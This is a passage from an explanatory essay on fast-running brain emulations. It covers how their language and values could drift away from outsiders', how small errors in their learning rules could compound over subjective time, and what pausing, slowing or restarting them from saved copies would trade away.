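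A community of fast emulations would also develop its own language. A thousand years separate modern English from Old English, which English speakers today can't read without lessons. At 1,000×, the community would live through that much time in one calendar year. Some languages change more slowly, though. Icelanders can still read sagas written some 800 years ago with modest help. Recordings of its founders might slow the change in a fast community's language, and the community would have a reason to keep up the outsiders' language if it sold them its work.

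Cain and Ryskin's results suggest that individuals would change along with the community, even those who had grown up outside it. Their participants mostly followed the current meanings of words rather than those of their youth. The emulations could therefore go on understanding one another, but their language would grow different from that of outsiders. After a few centuries, an emulation might use an ordinary word such as "fair" or "family" in a sense that outsiders would misunderstand without noticing.

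Manners and morals could change just as much. People in 1900 and 2000 disagreed about marriage, religion and the treatment of children, and a fast community could go through a change of that size between two monthly meetings with its employer. Its members would still be human, as medieval people were, but they would be culturally foreign to their employer. An employer who had chosen them for their shared values could not assume that those values had lasted.

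### Small errors in the rules for learning

All of this assumes that the emulation learns as a human brain does. Learning is the most uncertain part of building an emulation, according to the 2026 LessWrong memo. Scientists have good equations for how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds. Lasting changes in synapses take minutes to hours, and new connections form over days to weeks. These slower changes involve more complicated chemistry, which researchers understand less well. To see how individual synapses change in a working brain, they would have to image the same tissue repeatedly, but the methods that show enough detail destroy the tissue.

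The memo argues that thinking from moment to moment is fairly robust, since people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. Learning seems more delicate. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, make it harder to form memories, and a night without sleep disrupts how they are stored. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore talk and reason normally at first, then change as someone might after years on a drug, or end up in a state that no living brain can reach.

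Small errors matter more as subjective time passes, but how much more depends on the kind of error. Suppose the rules leave a synapse 0.01% too strong or too weak after each subjective day.

| Kind of error | After 8 hours | After 1 year | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always too strong, and compounding | 0.003% | 3.7% | 39 times too strong |
| Random in direction | 0.006% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
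| Always too strong, but the brain corrects 1% of the excess each day | 0.003% | 1% | 1% |

Real brains have processes that keep synapses in check, so the last row may be closer to the truth than the first. But the emulation has to model those processes too, and if the level they pull synapses towards is slightly wrong, they will keep synapses at that wrong level.

Consistent errors can also slip past Sandberg and Bostrom's requirement that a model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Random noise partly cancels itself out, so over *t* days it grows with the square root of *t*, while an uncorrected bias grows in proportion to *t*. If the daily noise is *σ* and the daily bias is *b*, the bias overtakes the noise after

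*t = (σ/b)² days*

A bias one hundredth the size of the noise would be almost impossible to detect in an afternoon's testing. It would overtake the noise after 10,000 subjective days, or 27 years, which at 1,000× is ten days after launch. At that speed, a model that its makers had checked for a few hours could go through a subjective century in five weeks. At the memo's top speed of 5×, the century would take twenty years, which leaves much more time to notice that something is wrong.

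At 1,000×, testers can run an emulation for a subjective year in under nine hours and look for signs of trouble. They could compare a 60-year-old emulation with 60-year-old people, but nobody knows how a healthy mind of 200 behaves, so at that age they could not tell a fault in the model from the normal effects of such a long life. The test would also put a person through all those years.

### Pausing, slowing down and starting again

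An emulation could pause for a month after each subjective decade. Its friends outside would then live through about a month for each of its decades, instead of less than four days. Running at 10× would narrow the gap further, because a subjective century would take ten years. Both remedies help with language, news and relationships, but both give up much of the speed.

Neither remedy does much about rigidity, internally generated boredom or errors in learning, because these depend on how much the emulation has experienced. A hundred years of work gives the same brain a hundred years of experience, whether the work takes five weeks or a century of real time. Running the emulation more slowly mainly gives outsiders more chances to intervene.

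If the company restores a copy saved ten subjective years ago, it removes the rigidity and boredom of those years and any damage to the synapses, but also everything the emulation learned. The new run must recover the results from notes, which grow with each restart. Suppose that a company restarts the same emulation every ten years for a thousand years, and that reading up on each earlier decade takes a month. The hundredth run would spend more than eight of its ten years reading, and catching up would take about 41% of the millennium. Good summaries would reduce the reading, but they would leave out many of the hunches that make one long memory valuable.

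A restart doesn't correct the learning rules either, so the same errors begin to build up again. It is also hard to know how far back to go when a mind has changed too slowly for anyone to say when the trouble started. People could wake an old saved copy, ask it and the current one the same questions, and compare their answers. They would still have to decide whether any difference meant that the mind had been damaged or had grown wiser.

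At 1,000×, restarting an emulation from a copy saved ten subjective years ago sets it back less than four days in outside time, so it still speaks the same language as people outside and remembers what happened last week. Its husband gets back the person he married, but the emulation loses ten years of its life, including any friends it made in that time. Hanson expects ems to regard the end of a short-lived copy as something they choose not to remember, rather than as a death, but that view is harder to accept when the loss is a decade instead of an afternoon's work.
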